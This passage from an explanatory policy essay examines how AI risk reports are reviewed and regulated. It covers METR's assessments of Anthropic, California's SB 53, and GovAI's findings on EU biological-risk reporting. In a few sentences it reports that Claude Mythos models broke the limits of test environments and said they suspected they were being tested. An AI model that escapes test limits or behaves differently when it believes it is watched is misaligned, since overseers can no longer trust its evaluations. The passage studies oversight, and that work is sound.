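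Better access also did not give the public more evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason because publishing a faster way to build AI could itself increase the risk. But METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation.

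METR had also reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

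### What remains valid when a new model arrives

One advantage of a late review is thus that reviewers can see how a model behaved in its first months of use. But this evidence is mostly about a model the company is about to replace.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate why the reason for a low risk rating matters. Each estimates the risk of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities that its model would try to cause one, that the model would be able to, and that nobody would stop it.

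| | Would try | Would be able to | Nobody stops it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, current model | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Company B, current model | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Company A, new model | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Company B, new model | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |

Both companies start with the same risk and would probably call it "low". If a new model is as capable as company B's, company A's risk rises fiftyfold and company B's stays the same. METR judged that Anthropic in July was more like company A. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right for those models, but it mostly doesn't apply to a much more capable one.

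Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's argument about misalignment may start out simple and rely heavily on the model's limited abilities, as long as the risk is only just plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need evidence about the model's tendencies and about internal controls. METR's review suggests that the evidence on tendencies and controls was not yet good enough.

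Some parts of the August argument carry over to a more capable model better than others. The list of pathways mostly remains valid, though new abilities can open others. Safeguards remain in place, but Anthropic has to check that they still work. Experience with earlier models is weaker evidence the more the new model differs from them. Anthropic has to establish the claim about covert capabilities and the results of alignment tests again from scratch.

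The November release shows that the tests can also become less informative. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model broke the limits of a test environment much less often than Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic said this made its real behaviour harder to predict. The better results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be for a model that didn't suspect a test. This is one of the four ways Anthropic had said its argument could fail.

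### California's duties to keep the analysis current

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As enacted, the law contains three duties to update, none of which requires a full risk report like Anthropic's.

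| What the developer must keep current | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework for managing catastrophic risk | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| A summary of its catastrophic risk assessments for a model | Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

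The yearly review covers the company's procedures, not its conclusions about particular models. If a developer learns in March that it misjudged a model it released in January, the yearly review doesn't require it to publish a corrected assessment. The EU's Code would require an update if the new information materially undermined the developer's reasons for accepting the risk.

The duty on internal use is the most interesting because it covers models, like Model 2, that a company uses but never sells. Its three-month interval is also no longer than the shortest one in Anthropic's policy. But a developer can choose a longer schedule if it is reasonable, and the law requires only a summary of whatever assessment the company has made. Officials who receive a short, reassuring summary may be unable to tell whether the assessment was thorough.

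Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs the flexibility. He also pointed out that it had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version.

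The state's rules may not last. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn, and it would override significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

### What regulators can't see or compare

A regulator with the right to demand reports may still learn less from them than it needs to. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, identifies three problems with what providers tell the EU's AI Office.

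Providers measure biological risk with different methods and baselines and report the results in different formats. For example, two companies might test the same model on beginners and both find that 30 per cent complete a laboratory task with its help. One company compares them with people who could search the web, of whom 20 per cent succeed. The other compares them with people who had no help at all, of whom 10 per cent succeed. The first would report that the model makes success 1.5 times as likely, and the second three times as likely. An official who ranked the two reports would see a difference that comes only from the baselines.

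GovAI also finds that most tests cover the version of a model that ordinary customers get. Companies pay less consistent attention to other settings, such as "trusted access" programmes, in which selected users may get a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's contractor platforms were another such setting. A test of the public version of Claude, with its filters on, would not have revealed that 50,000 people were using Claude without those filters.

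The third problem is that the AI Office knows little about how providers monitor for new biological risks before and after release, who in the company hears about them, and what happens next. A provider may report that it monitors its models without showing whether a worrying result would reach anyone who could withdraw a model. GovAI recommends that providers link each capability threshold to a named response, report uplift in a standard format, and set up procedures for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

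A standard format would make reports easier to compare, but it could encourage companies to measure only what it requires. The contractor gap would not have appeared in a form that listed only public releases and trusted access. A standard form would still need an open-ended question for providers about who else can use the model.

### Who should do the analysis

A developer can see far more than anyone else. No outsider could have searched 481 million internal records without the company's help. A developer's staff also know how they trained a model and can act on a finding the same day. When Anthropic learned in April that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, it contained the problem within 90 minutes.

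Outsiders can apparently analyze risk almost as fast as developers once they have similar access, at least on a single subject. METR's assessment of automated research describes the company in October and came out on 5 November, so its information was at most five weeks old, close to the 30 days Anthropic took for its own report. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for leaving the analysis to developers than it first seems.

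The main objection to a developer's own risk report is that the developer has an interest in the result. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy decide whether a report is adequate, and in October the company filed papers to sell shares to the public. A rating of "high" could cost it a lot of money. This doesn't show that anyone slanted the conclusions. The company published several embarrassing facts, and it raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments supported a lower one. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But readers can't assume that every developer will be as frank, or that Anthropic will continue to be.

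Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 check the draft section on misalignment against internal messages and documents. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, criticized one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticized Anthropic for removing every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. The company called the criticisms fair and published them, but it didn't fully address them before releasing the report. Such checks are quick enough to repeat every week, but they can't replace an independent reviewer, because the reviewer here was one of the models under assessment.

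Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside checking is not enough by itself. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an auditor has no standard to audit against. Cotra therefore thinks companies should publish the evidence so that many experts can debate what it means. This fits METR's experience, since its staff saw the evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it. A company with a good reason to keep evidence secret could at least show it to a regulator and to more than one group of reviewers.

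Outsiders can also apply one method to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A study like this avoids some of the differences GovAI describes between reports, but the companies have to agree to take part.

None of these reviews covers much beyond the developers. In its misalignment argument, Anthropic treats harm from customers' use as less likely than harm from its own internal use, and the four risks in its policy do not include ordinary mistakes that spread through other firms' products. If Claude suggested a dose calculator that assumed a 70 kg patient, and a hundred hospitals installed it, the error would not involve sabotage, weapon-making or faster AI research. It would fall outside the report, so a reviewer of the report would have no reason to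 look for it.
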